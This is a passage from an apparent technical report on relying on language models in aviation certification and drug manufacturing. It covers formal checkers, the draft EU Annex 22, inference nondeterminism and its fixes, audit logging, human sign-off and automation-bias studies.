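The formal statement is the hardest of these to get right, because the checker can't verify that it matches what the engineers meant. Suppose the translation uses total fuel where the requirement specifies usable fuel, and 60 kg at the bottom of the tanks is unusable. The caution then appears when 540 kg of usable fuel remains. At 1,100 kg an hour, that lasts about 29 minutes, less than the 30 the crew needs, but the proof is still valid. A worse mistake is a condition that can never be true, such as fuel being below 600 kg and above 6,000 kg at once, because any software satisfies a requirement that never applies.

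A person who knows the aircraft should therefore write or approve the formal statement, even if a model drafts it. The team can also test the statement by describing one flight in which the caution appears on time and one in which it appears too late, then confirming that the statement allows the first and forbids the second. Another good test is to try to prove the statement for a program that never shows the caution. If that proof succeeds, the statement is wrong.

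Citation checking is a more everyday use of the same design. The model must support each claim with an exact quotation, a document number and a page, and a script looks for the quotation in the current revision. This catches invented quotations, outdated revisions and wrong page numbers. It doesn't show that the passage supports the claim, or that no other page contradicts it. A model that reports a safety limit as an operating range, as the licensing tool in the previous section did, can still cite a real page for every number.

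Part of a judgement can be broken into claims of this kind. In the low-fuel example, a model that rejects the 600 kg threshold might give these reasons:

| Model's claim | What a checker can verify | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft burns 1,500 kg an hour in climb | The quoted figure is in the current performance manual | Whether it holds for a heavy aircraft on a hot day |
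| 600 kg lasts 24 minutes at that rate | The arithmetic | Nothing |
| 24 minutes is too short | The system requirement says 30 | Whether 30 is the right figure |
| No other phase of flight burns fuel faster | Every row in the manual's table | Whether the table covers cases such as an engine failure |

The person now answers three fairly narrow questions instead of assessing an essay. All three concern what the documents leave out, where an engineer's knowledge of the aircraft is most useful.

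The design works better for reporting faults than for reporting that there are none. Engineers can check a reported fault, such as a sequence of sensor readings that makes the software fail, by running the sequence. To verify that no such sequence exists, they need a proof or a check of every case.

### Europe's draft rule for medicine factories

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, proposed much blunter rules for drug manufacturers in a draft annex on AI to the EU rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these applications would have to be static, so that they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so that identical inputs give identical outputs. Under the draft, manufacturers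 should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, but could use them for non-critical work if a qualified person remained responsible for checking that the outputs were suitable.

The models that the draft does allow would have to pass a demanding test. Before testing starts, an expert in the process must set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process being replaced. The test data must include rare cases and every relevant subgroup, with enough examples of each for adequate statistical confidence. A separate packaging site would presumably count as a subgroup, so a test that met this requirement might have revealed the error in the consultant's story. The model's developers must not have access to the test data. The manufacturer should consider having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

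IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the drug makers' international trade body, points out that EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S. The wording therefore matters, and the meaning of "critical" is still unclear. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) complained that the draft never explains what a "direct impact" is. In the overheated dryer example from the first section, a model that decides whether to release the batch is clearly a critical application, and one that corrects the spelling in the investigation report clearly isn't. A model that summarises the temperature records for the person who decides could change the decision if it left out the worst ten minutes, but the draft doesn't settle whether that use is critical.

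Ib Alstrup of the Danish Medicines Agency, who leads the drafting, explained the exclusion of language models at a conference in December 2025. According to an unofficial summary by McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, Alstrup was concerned that the models produce confident false statements and tend to give answers when they should express uncertainty. The drafting group was considering three options for critical uses: keeping the ban, allowing language models with human oversight, or allowing them with technical controls, usually called guardrails. Alstrup doubted that people can stay vigilant while reviewing large volumes of mostly correct output.

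The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on the question. Invited experts spoke in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on 1 July. The questions EMA put to the experts, listed on its *Good manufacturing practice* page, include how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain fabricated data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) had speakers from industry associations leading all six topics, which is a reason for some caution about any consensus in the report EMA expects from the workshop.

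The checker designs suggest a partial answer to the question about guardrails. A program that matches quotations to their sources can stop almost all fabricated quotations, but no comparable program can confirm that an overheated batch is safe.

The ban may not last. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, says the drafters had to decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider their impact on the product and how manufacturers could reduce the risk. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that dropping the ban would make little difference, because language models would struggle to meet the draft's other requirements. For example, a manufacturer can't easily prove that its test data were independent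 of the training data if it doesn't know what the model was trained on. That seems right for published cases, but a company's own unpublished records are a much better basis for a test if it has kept them from the developer.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. A manufacturer would be unwise to build a critical process around a language model on the assumption that the final text will drop the ban.

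### Should a critical model have to give identical outputs?

The draft states the rule on identical outputs without arguing for it. A defender could argue as follows:

1. A manufacturer should rely on a model in a critical use only if it has evidence of how the model will behave there.
2. That evidence comes from tests carried out beforehand.
3. A test shows how a model will behave later only if the same input always gives the same output.
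4. A language model may give different outputs for the same input.
5. So tests can't show how a language model will behave, and manufacturers should not rely on one in a critical use.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is true of language models as most people run them, although an operator can make some of them repeat their outputs exactly, as the next section explains. This argument does not exclude a model run that way, yet the draft still bans it by name. Alstrup's worry about confident falsehoods would explain the ban better, but requiring identical outputs doesn't prevent falsehoods, because a model that always invents the same test result meets the rule.

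The third premise is the weakest. A camera that inspects vials never sees exactly the same image twice, so even a deterministic model works almost entirely on untested inputs. The manufacturer uses the model's performance on a sample to estimate how often it will be right on new vials. The manufacturer can do the same for a model whose outputs vary, though it needs repeated runs to measure the variation. The draft allows this reasoning for deterministic models, since it calls for error rates and statistical confidence.

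Because consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, the rule can exclude the better model. Suppose a deterministic model misses 5 percent of defective vials, while another misses 2 percent but sometimes gives different results for the same borderline vial. The draft would allow only the first, even though the second protects patients better.

Defenders can fairly reply that the draft doesn't treat identical outputs as sufficient, because the model must also match the performance of the process it replaces. Repeatability also lets an inspector run the stored input again after a complaint and confirm that the record is genuine. And it prevents people from rerunning a model until they get the answer they want. If a model's outputs vary, it may reject a bad batch nine times out of ten and still approve it if someone runs it often enough.

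These are good reasons to want repeatable outputs, but a manufacturer can get most of the benefit in other ways. It can protect the stored output against alteration, log every run automatically and make the first verdict count unless someone records a reason to repeat the run. An absolute rule makes more sense if inspectors don't trust manufacturers to keep such logs honestly.

Another objection is that people don't give identical outputs either. Klimas argues in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)* that regulators should qualify a model as they qualify the people who inspect injectable drugs for visible defects. The industry uses the Knapp test for this, in which inspectors examine a set of containers many times to estimate each container's probability of rejection. Containers that people reject at least 70 percent of the time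 form the "reject zone". If people reject those containers 85 percent of the time on average, a machine that replaces the inspectors has to reach at least 85 percent. The test measures variation and sets a limit based on it, without requiring the variation to be zero.

The comparison is persuasive for narrow tasks, but less so for judgements such as whether a batch is safe after a dryer overheats. No set of test cases covers the ways manufacturing can go wrong as thoroughly as a tray of vials covers cracks and particles. Klimas also concedes that when AI behaves unexpectedly, the failure can be more abrupt and systemic than human error. Klimas would still consider excluding AI from irreversible batch-release decisions and from controls that run without human oversight, so the two sides are closer than the wording of the ban suggests.

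The requirement that a model match the process it replaces is easier to defend, though manufacturers have concerns about it too. IFPMA says regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people, and that setting a fair one requires measuring how well people perform. ISPE notes that a model may change the process so much that no direct comparison is possible. Even then, a company can usually test its staff and the model on the same past cases.

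Aviation had a similar dispute twenty years earlier. The 1992 edition of DO-178 allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In a 2003 order on software approval, the FAA warned against reading this too restrictively. If an applicant could show that every possible variation in a tool's output was correct, the tool counted as deterministic for qualification. A model that writes a different valid proof on each run fits that reading well if a trusted checker checks each one, but a model that accepts a requirement on one run and rejects it on another doesn't, because at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

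The same distinction would improve Annex 22. Regulators could allow harmless variation in wording, or in the route to a verified answer, and limit harmful variation in the verdict by setting a maximum flip rate that is stricter where errors have worse consequences. For the most serious decisions, the limit might be so low that no practical test could show that a model meets it. Regulators would then ban the model from those decisions for lack of evidence, rather than because of its type.

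### New standards for AI in aviation and functional safety

Several bodies are writing standards for AI in safety-critical products, but these mostly don't cover a company's review model. The three main efforts were all unfinished at the end of 2025, so anyone who plans to cite one should check its current edition.

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards in Europe and the United States, began working together on ED-324/ARP6983 in 2019. According to its title, it is a process standard for aeronautical products that implement AI, such as the runway-finding camera in the first section. It does not cover a model that reviews the camera's requirements, a use that DO-330 still governs.

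In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposed framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU AI Act. It took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. The framework is aimed mainly at AI that assists or works alongside people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, so a design office that uses a model to comment on documents should not expect the framework to replace tool qualification.

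ISO/IEC 22440, a planned set of technical specifications on AI and functional safety, comes closest to covering review tools. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The specifications build on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers both AI inside a safety function and AI used to design and develop one. The report puts AI used only during development in separate classes. A model that reviews the requirements for a safety function could reasonably belong in one of them, but the report contains only guidance, so a company cannot claim compliance with it.

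For now, a company that wants to rely on a review model has to use the older rules on tools. Those rules were not written for language models, but they require the company to say what people will stop checking, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

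## Making a model's run repeatable

Setting a language model's temperature to zero switches off random sampling. Identical prompts often still produce different answers, because the probabilities the model computes can change slightly from one run to the next.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. The same thing happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The true total is 1,012. Real chips work in binary, but they also round, so the order of addition can change their totals too. *Defeating Nondeterminism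 in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders.

The order changes because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, which is much faster than handling them one at a time. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on the server's graphics chips (GPUs), and they divide up the work according to the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. If there is only one request, the kernel keeps two parts of the chip busy by splitting the sum between them, so it adds the numbers in pairs. If there are four requests, both parts have enough work without splitting, so each part adds all four numbers of a request from left to right. With the numbers above, an engineer would get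 1,010 at night, when the server is quiet, and 1,000 on a busy morning.

A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. People often blame this for differences in a model's output, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that it is mostly not the cause. Its researchers ran the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results. The kernels that run a language model generally don't depend on which calculation finishes first, so the same batch gives the same output. But a user can't control what else is in the batch, because that depends on what other people send to the server at that moment.

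Running one request at a time does not always make a model's answers repeatable. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that the default code for one part of the calculation on Nvidia's H100 chip gave different answers to the same prompt even when the server had no other requests. When they disabled that code, the answers matched. A team that runs one request at a time should therefore still test whether its outputs repeat.

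### How one token changes the rest

Most rounding differences are harmless because the most probable token is well ahead of the others, but they can change which token ranks first when two nearly tie. Qi and colleagues traced one such case on the H100. At the 280th step, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, and another token overtook it. That drop of 0.125 was the smallest possible change for a value of that size in the number format they used.

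The new token then becomes part of the model's input, so everything after it can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they diverged almost at once.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens with a single prompt. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had a less than 8 percent chance of matching. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to kernels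 that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference would not matter in a review, but others might. Qi and colleagues looked at 188 requests that required a model to call a software function, and two of the calls changed when the batch changed. An agent that makes a different call could open a different file.

### Four ways to fix the order

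Engineers have proposed four main remedies since September 2025. The table lists each remedy's overhead and what must stay fixed for a run to repeat on the same machine and software.

| Method | How it works | Measured cost | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | The kernels add in the same order whatever the batch size | 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second in one set of tests, more than double the time in another | Nothing further |
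| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | The server generates tokens the fast way, then checks them in blocks of a fixed size | About 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in 11 needs repeatable output | The size of the checking blocks |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | The server reads each prompt separately, then generates tokens in a batch of fixed size | Slower than ordinary batching in nearly every test, but 15 to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels | The size of the generating batch |
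| BlockLock (Qi and colleagues) | The server pads prompts to a standard length and keeps the number in each batch fixed | 0.5 to 0.8% more time in one software package, 5.4 to 6.9% in another | The batch size and the standard lengths |

Batch-invariant kernels give the broadest guarantee, since the batch can grow or shrink without affecting the answer. They are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first version of its kernels and 42 after an improvement. The kernels also slow down other users of the same server. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed repeatable output to ten that didn't, the server produced 415 tokens per second in total, compared with 931 when all 11 ran normally.

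LLM-42 avoids this by checking only the requests that need repeatable output. The same model reprocesses the new tokens in fixed-size blocks, so the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If the check gives a different token, the server discards everything from that point and continues from the checked version. The user sees only checked tokens. With one such request among 11, the server reached 911 tokens per second.

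Two studies disagree on how well LLM-42 performs when every request needs checking. Gond and colleagues found it faster than batch-invariant kernels in seven of eight workloads, and it recomputed at most 11 percent of tokens. Zhao and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found it slower than those kernels. In their tests, the server discarded 18 percent of its tokens with a small model and 45 percent with a model that uses only part of its network for each token. The teams used different models and loads, so they may both be right, and a company should time the method on its own work.

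CoRun suits a server that is always busy. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, the server always generated text in a batch of 256 places and filled any empty ones with dummy tokens. With one real request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 places. Qi and colleagues built their own version, which took more than three times as long as ordinary batching for a group of four requests.

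The evidence that CoRun's outputs repeat is also limited. Zhao and colleagues checked 32 prompts on each of three models, and every answer matched, but the answers were at most eight tokens long. In the Feynman experiment, nothing differed before the 103rd token, so such a short test could miss later differences. Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical proof that covers longer answers, but it assumes that every kernel behaves as described. A company that adopts the method should test it on answers as long as those it will use in practice.

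BlockLock has the lowest measured overhead, and Qi and colleagues tested it much more thoroughly. They ran each prompt ten times alongside different requests and compared every pair of runs. Answers were identical in 53 percent of pairs with ordinary batching and in all pairs with BlockLock. BlockLock's overhead rises when prompts vary greatly in length, because the server pads the short ones. One group of code-editing prompts took 43.5 percent longer. Qi and colleagues did not test models that use only part of their network for each token, as many large models do.

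None of the four guarantees the same output on a different type of chip or after a software update, because either can change how the kernels add numbers. Zhao and colleagues also exclude changes to the number format and to how many GPUs share the model. Exact repeats are therefore guaranteed only while the company keeps the same machine and software. A sensible precaution is to store a few dozen prompts with their outputs, rerun the prompts after every update, and compare the results character by character.

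A small review team may not need any of these methods. It can run its own server and send one request at a time, so that the batch size never changes. Gond and colleagues reject this because it wastes most of the server's capacity, which is a serious problem for a company with millions of users but less so for a small team. If a model took one minute per requirement, it would finish the previous section's 1,000 requirements in about 17 hours, while the engineers needed 167 hours to read them.

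### What else has to stay the same

Fixing the arithmetic helps only if the model receives the same input and runs with the same settings. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, warns against relying on a software container, which packages a program with the software it needs. A container doesn't identify the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the run's settings or the hardware, and it doesn't guarantee identical results on a GPU. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists similar details needed to rebuild a model exactly, down to the compiler version and GPU driver.

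For a review, the list looks something like this:

| Item | How it can change the answer | How to freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and number format | A retrained or compressed model gives different probabilities | Keep the files, with a checksum that reveals any alteration |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | The same sentence becomes a different series of tokens | Keep it with the weights |
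| System prompt, the standing instructions before the user's text | A new instruction can change what counts as a fault | Put it under version control |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely | Store them with every call |
| Retrieval index | A search finds a new revision or ranks the passages differently | Keep a copy, and store the passages it returned |
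| Tool results | A database or web page changes | Store each result and supply it again in the repeat |
| Date and time | The model or a tool works from today's date | Give the model and its tools a fixed date |
| Serving software, drivers and chips | The kernels add in a different order | Keep a container and the machine |

Random sampling can be repeated exactly, because the software computes its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. On a shared server, the software must also tie the random numbers to the request, as CoRun does, or another user's request may use up a number meant for this one.

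A model's answer can depend on the date of the run, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a model checks whether the instruments in a test report were within their calibration period. On 3 March, it accepts a pressure gauge whose certificate expires on 31 March. An auditor repeats the run in May, and the model rejects the gauge. Each answer may be correct for the day it was given, but the auditor could waste hours looking for an arithmetic error. Putting the test date in the prompt and asking about that date avoids this problem.

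Repeating a run also requires the stored tool results. If the agent looked up a supplier's failure rate in a live database, the same query next year may return a better figure. That could be a good reason to reopen the decision, but it doesn't help anyone check how the model reached the original one. The auditor needs the old figure to repeat the run and can look up the new one separately.

### What hosted services offer

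A company that runs a model on its own server can freeze every item in the table, at least until the hardware fails. If it instead uses a hosted service, where the model runs on the provider's computers, it controls the prompt and its own documents and tools, while the provider controls the weights, the tokenizer, the chips and how requests are batched.

On several recent models, customers can no longer even set the temperature to zero. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support custom temperatures. The model also doesn't report token probabilities, which would have shown customers where two tokens nearly tied. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* notes give the same temperature restriction for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Haiku 5.5 can also reject a request that sets the temperature.

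Setting a seed does not reliably make a run repeatable. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting for one of its interfaces, but describes the outputs as only "(mostly) deterministic". The service also returns a "system fingerprint", which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. If the fingerprint changes, the customer knows that something in that combination has changed. But Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same.

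OpenAI may be phasing out the seed. A user on its forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the older interface marks the seed as deprecated and the newer one doesn't have it. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through the newer interface, so an agent built on it could not set a seed. Cohere, another provider, offers a seed that it says will return the same tokens, but adds that model updates may invalidate it.

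Models can also change without a new name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its models encoded images, and it advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A company that had tested either model on wiring diagrams in the previous few days no longer had valid results. On 3 November, Anthropic listed three existing models whose text carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as a model's work. Such watermarks usually influence the choice of tokens, so adding one could change the wording of an answer.

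Some names are meant to change. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind "chat-latest", so nobody should use that name in a formal review. A name that refers to one fixed version is much better, although it doesn't fix the batch or the hardware, and the provider will eventually withdraw the model. (Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice.)

A customer using a hosted model usually can't get exact repeats, but it can store everything it sends and receives. It can also run a fixed set of test cases every week and compare the verdicts with earlier ones. A sudden rise in differences would suggest that the provider has changed something, even if the release notes don't mention it.

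### An agent that makes 80 calls

Repeating one answer is much easier than repeating an agent's whole run. The nuclear screening software described earlier makes more than 80 model calls for one applicability determination. Suppose there are exactly 80, and each returns identical text with probability 0.995 when it receives the same input, independently of the others. The chance that the whole run repeats is

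0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one audit in three would therefore end in a mismatch even though nobody had done anything wrong. For the whole run to repeat 99 percent of the time, each call could differ at most about once in 8,000 runs.

For a shared server without any of the four methods, 0.995 may be far too high. Two runs of the Feynman prompt matched less than 8 percent of the time. Shorter answers would match more often because they have fewer places where two tokens could nearly tie, but many agents write long answers.

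Early differences cause the most trouble because they can change which files the agent opens later. If the fifth call differs, the 75 calls after it may be based on different evidence.

If the system stores the input and output of every call, an auditor can replay each call separately on its stored input, even if the previous call came out differently this time. A difference in call 5 then doesn't affect call 6. In a run of 80 calls, each with a 0.005 chance of differing on replay, an average of 0.4 calls will differ, and the auditor can see which ones and judge whether the differences matter. Steps done by ordinary software, such as arithmetic or matching a quotation to its source, should give the same result every time. If one doesn't, a file or a program has probably changed.

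The log needs little storage. A review that makes 80 calls, each involving 50,000 tokens of about four characters, produces 16 million characters, or roughly 16 megabytes. A thousand such reviews would take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Drawings and scanned pages need more space, but the log can refer to one stored copy instead of repeating it for every call.

Replaying the stored calls follows the path the agent took the first time, so it can't show how often a fresh run would take another path and reach a different verdict. To find out, the team has to run the agent from the beginning several times on its reference set.

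### Choosing a grade of repeatability

Before the first run, a team should decide which of three grades of repeatability a review needs, because nobody can recover a tool result that the software didn't store.

| Grade | What an auditor can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of the whole run | Run everything again and get identical text | The company's own server, frozen hardware and software, and stored tool results |
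| Replay of one step | Rerun any single call from its stored input | A complete log of every call |
| Same verdict at a measured rate | Run the review again and compare the verdict with the first one | Repeated runs on a reference set |

An exact repeat of the whole run makes most sense when the company relies on the model's output without checking it, or when an authority requires it. The draft European rules for medicine factories, for example, would require identical outputs from the models they allow in critical uses. An exact repeat is also the best grade for finding faults, because an engineer can change one thing and know that nothing else caused the difference. The company has to plan for the machine failing. It could buy a spare, or it could also store the intermediate outputs, so that reviewers could still work at the second grade.

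Replaying one step is a good default for agents, and for any model that filters what people read. In the previous section's example, a model picked 300 of 1,000 requirements for the engineers to review. Suppose one of the other 700 later turns out to be defective. To find out why the model left it out, the auditor can replay that one call without repeating the other 999. On a hosted service, the replay may return different wording, so the auditor compares the conclusion and the reasons rather than the exact text. The replay is possible only while the provider still offers the model.

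The third grade is enough when the model only comments and engineers still review everything in full, because a lost comment then does little harm. It is also the only grade a hosted service can support without a complete log. The team still has to measure the rate properly, which can mean 1,500 runs (300 cases, five times each).

An auditor can also use the measured rate to tell ordinary variation from a real change. Suppose two runs reach different verdicts in 2 percent of cases. An auditor who repeats 50 past decisions should expect about one different verdict. Four or more would occur only about 2 percent of the time if nothing had changed, so the auditor should then check whether the model, its settings or the documents are still the same. The auditor should expect more differences, however, if they chose the 50 decisions because they were difficult.

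## Keeping a person responsible for the decision

Even if a company can repeat a model's run exactly, a named person still has to sign the decision. By signing, that person makes four claims, and a model's contribution can weaken each to a different degree.

| What the signer claims | Meaning | How a model can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | I know enough to recognise a wrong answer | A fluent draft lets people sign work that they couldn't have written or corrected |
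| Authority | I may approve this, and I may refuse | The right to refuse survives on paper, but the schedule may assume that nobody uses it |
| Independence | I reached my own conclusion about somebody else's work | The reviewer starts from the model's conclusion |
| Examination | I looked at the evidence | The reviewer reads the model's summary instead |

Examination is the easiest to lose without anyone noticing, because a signature doesn't show what the engineer read before signing. In the low-fuel example, one engineer might open the performance manual and find the burn rate for climb, while another might read a model's summary that includes only the cruise rate.

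Independence can fail in a way that older procedures didn't anticipate. Suppose one engineer uses a model to write a requirement and a second engineer uses the same model to review it. Two people took part, as DO-178C requires for some objectives, but if the model leaves the climb phase out of the requirement, it may well fail to detect the omission in review.

The date beside a signature matters too, because a review added later can't have prevented a mistake. In a letter to the sunscreen maker Cosmobeauti Laboratories, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) objected that the people responsible for quality had backdated review steps on production records. The FDA requires staff to document such work when they do it.

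### The Purolea letter

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the company told them it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each batch.

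The FDA wrote that a company using AI to create documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It said Purolea had violated 21 CFR 211.22(c) by not properly reviewing these documents. That regulation makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug. Purolea's quality unit had also failed to ensure that staff reviewed batch records before releasing products.

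Investigators then found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably gives an acceptable product. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

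AI was a small part of what was wrong at the company, which could have received a warning letter without using it. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes, didn't adequately test its ingredients, and sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), doesn't think the FDA objects to drafting with AI. Richardson thinks that nobody reviewed the drafts, and that nobody at the company knew enough to see that they were wrong.

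Other companies can learn most from the missing validation, because a careful reading of the AI's documents might not have revealed it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI* makes a similar point about Purolea, that a procedure can look clean and professional while leaving out something fundamental. A reviewer can catch omissions only by comparing the documents with a list of requirements drawn from another source, such as the regulations. Much of that comparison is a rule check, but a competent person has to write the list.

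The letter leaves open how thorough the review has to be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the possibility of a standard that would allow less human review as evidence of a tool's reliability grows. It also notes that, until the FDA clarifies this, quality staff who may be held responsible for violations have little reason to review less. Whether or not it reduces review, a company needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

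### Reviewers with advice that is sometimes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Most of the recent experiments on it come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

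Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Using the model was voluntary, and about 70 percent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound, so the loss on the other half was probably larger than the average gap. Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the result can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

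Other experiments do include people working without AI, and some show large benefits. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers' scores for telling normal and abnormal findings apart rose from 68.9 to 90.0 percent with AI, where guessing would score 50 percent. But readers followed the AI in 70 percent of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76 percent of those where it raised a false alarm. They still did better overall because the AI was wrong in only 12 percent of cases. Agreement between readers also rose, from 26 to 72 percent, though some of that must be agreement on the AI's mistakes.

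The closest experiment to a certification review is from software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. In some reviews the developers started from nothing, and in others from a review written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted faults on average. The developers' final reviews identified a median of 50 percent, both when they started from ChatGPT's review and when they worked alone.

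The developers kept 89 percent of the issues that the model had raised and mostly commented on the same lines of code as the model. They reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The model was GPT-4, and a current one would find more. It is worrying that people who could find half the planted faults by themselves found hardly any of those the model had missed, and a better model wouldn't obviously fix that.

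For a third of the reviews, the developers instead received a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as a model's work. They kept nearly all of the list but saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at one company, where developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close each change.

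Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, though how much is unclear. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans where the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that didn't exist. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as clearly normal without the AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. But in an earlier mammography experiment, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly, and only 45.5 percent when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. Its first ten suggestions had all been correct, to establish its credibility.

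Doctors do overrule AI with good reason, however. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76, although the count leaves out cases in which most of them followed the AI when it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't, so there was no sign that doctors were copying its text.

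None of these people were certifying an aircraft or a plant, and most of their cases took minutes, so the percentages won't carry over to a 500-page safety case. But engineers probably aren't immune to something that affected trained physicians.

### Before or after the model

Reviewers who form a view before seeing the model's keep the independence that their signature is meant to certify. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order for code review, with the automated review shown only after the person has submitted comments. The model can still help when its opinion comes second. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which clinicians received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who received it after still did better than clinicians without AI.

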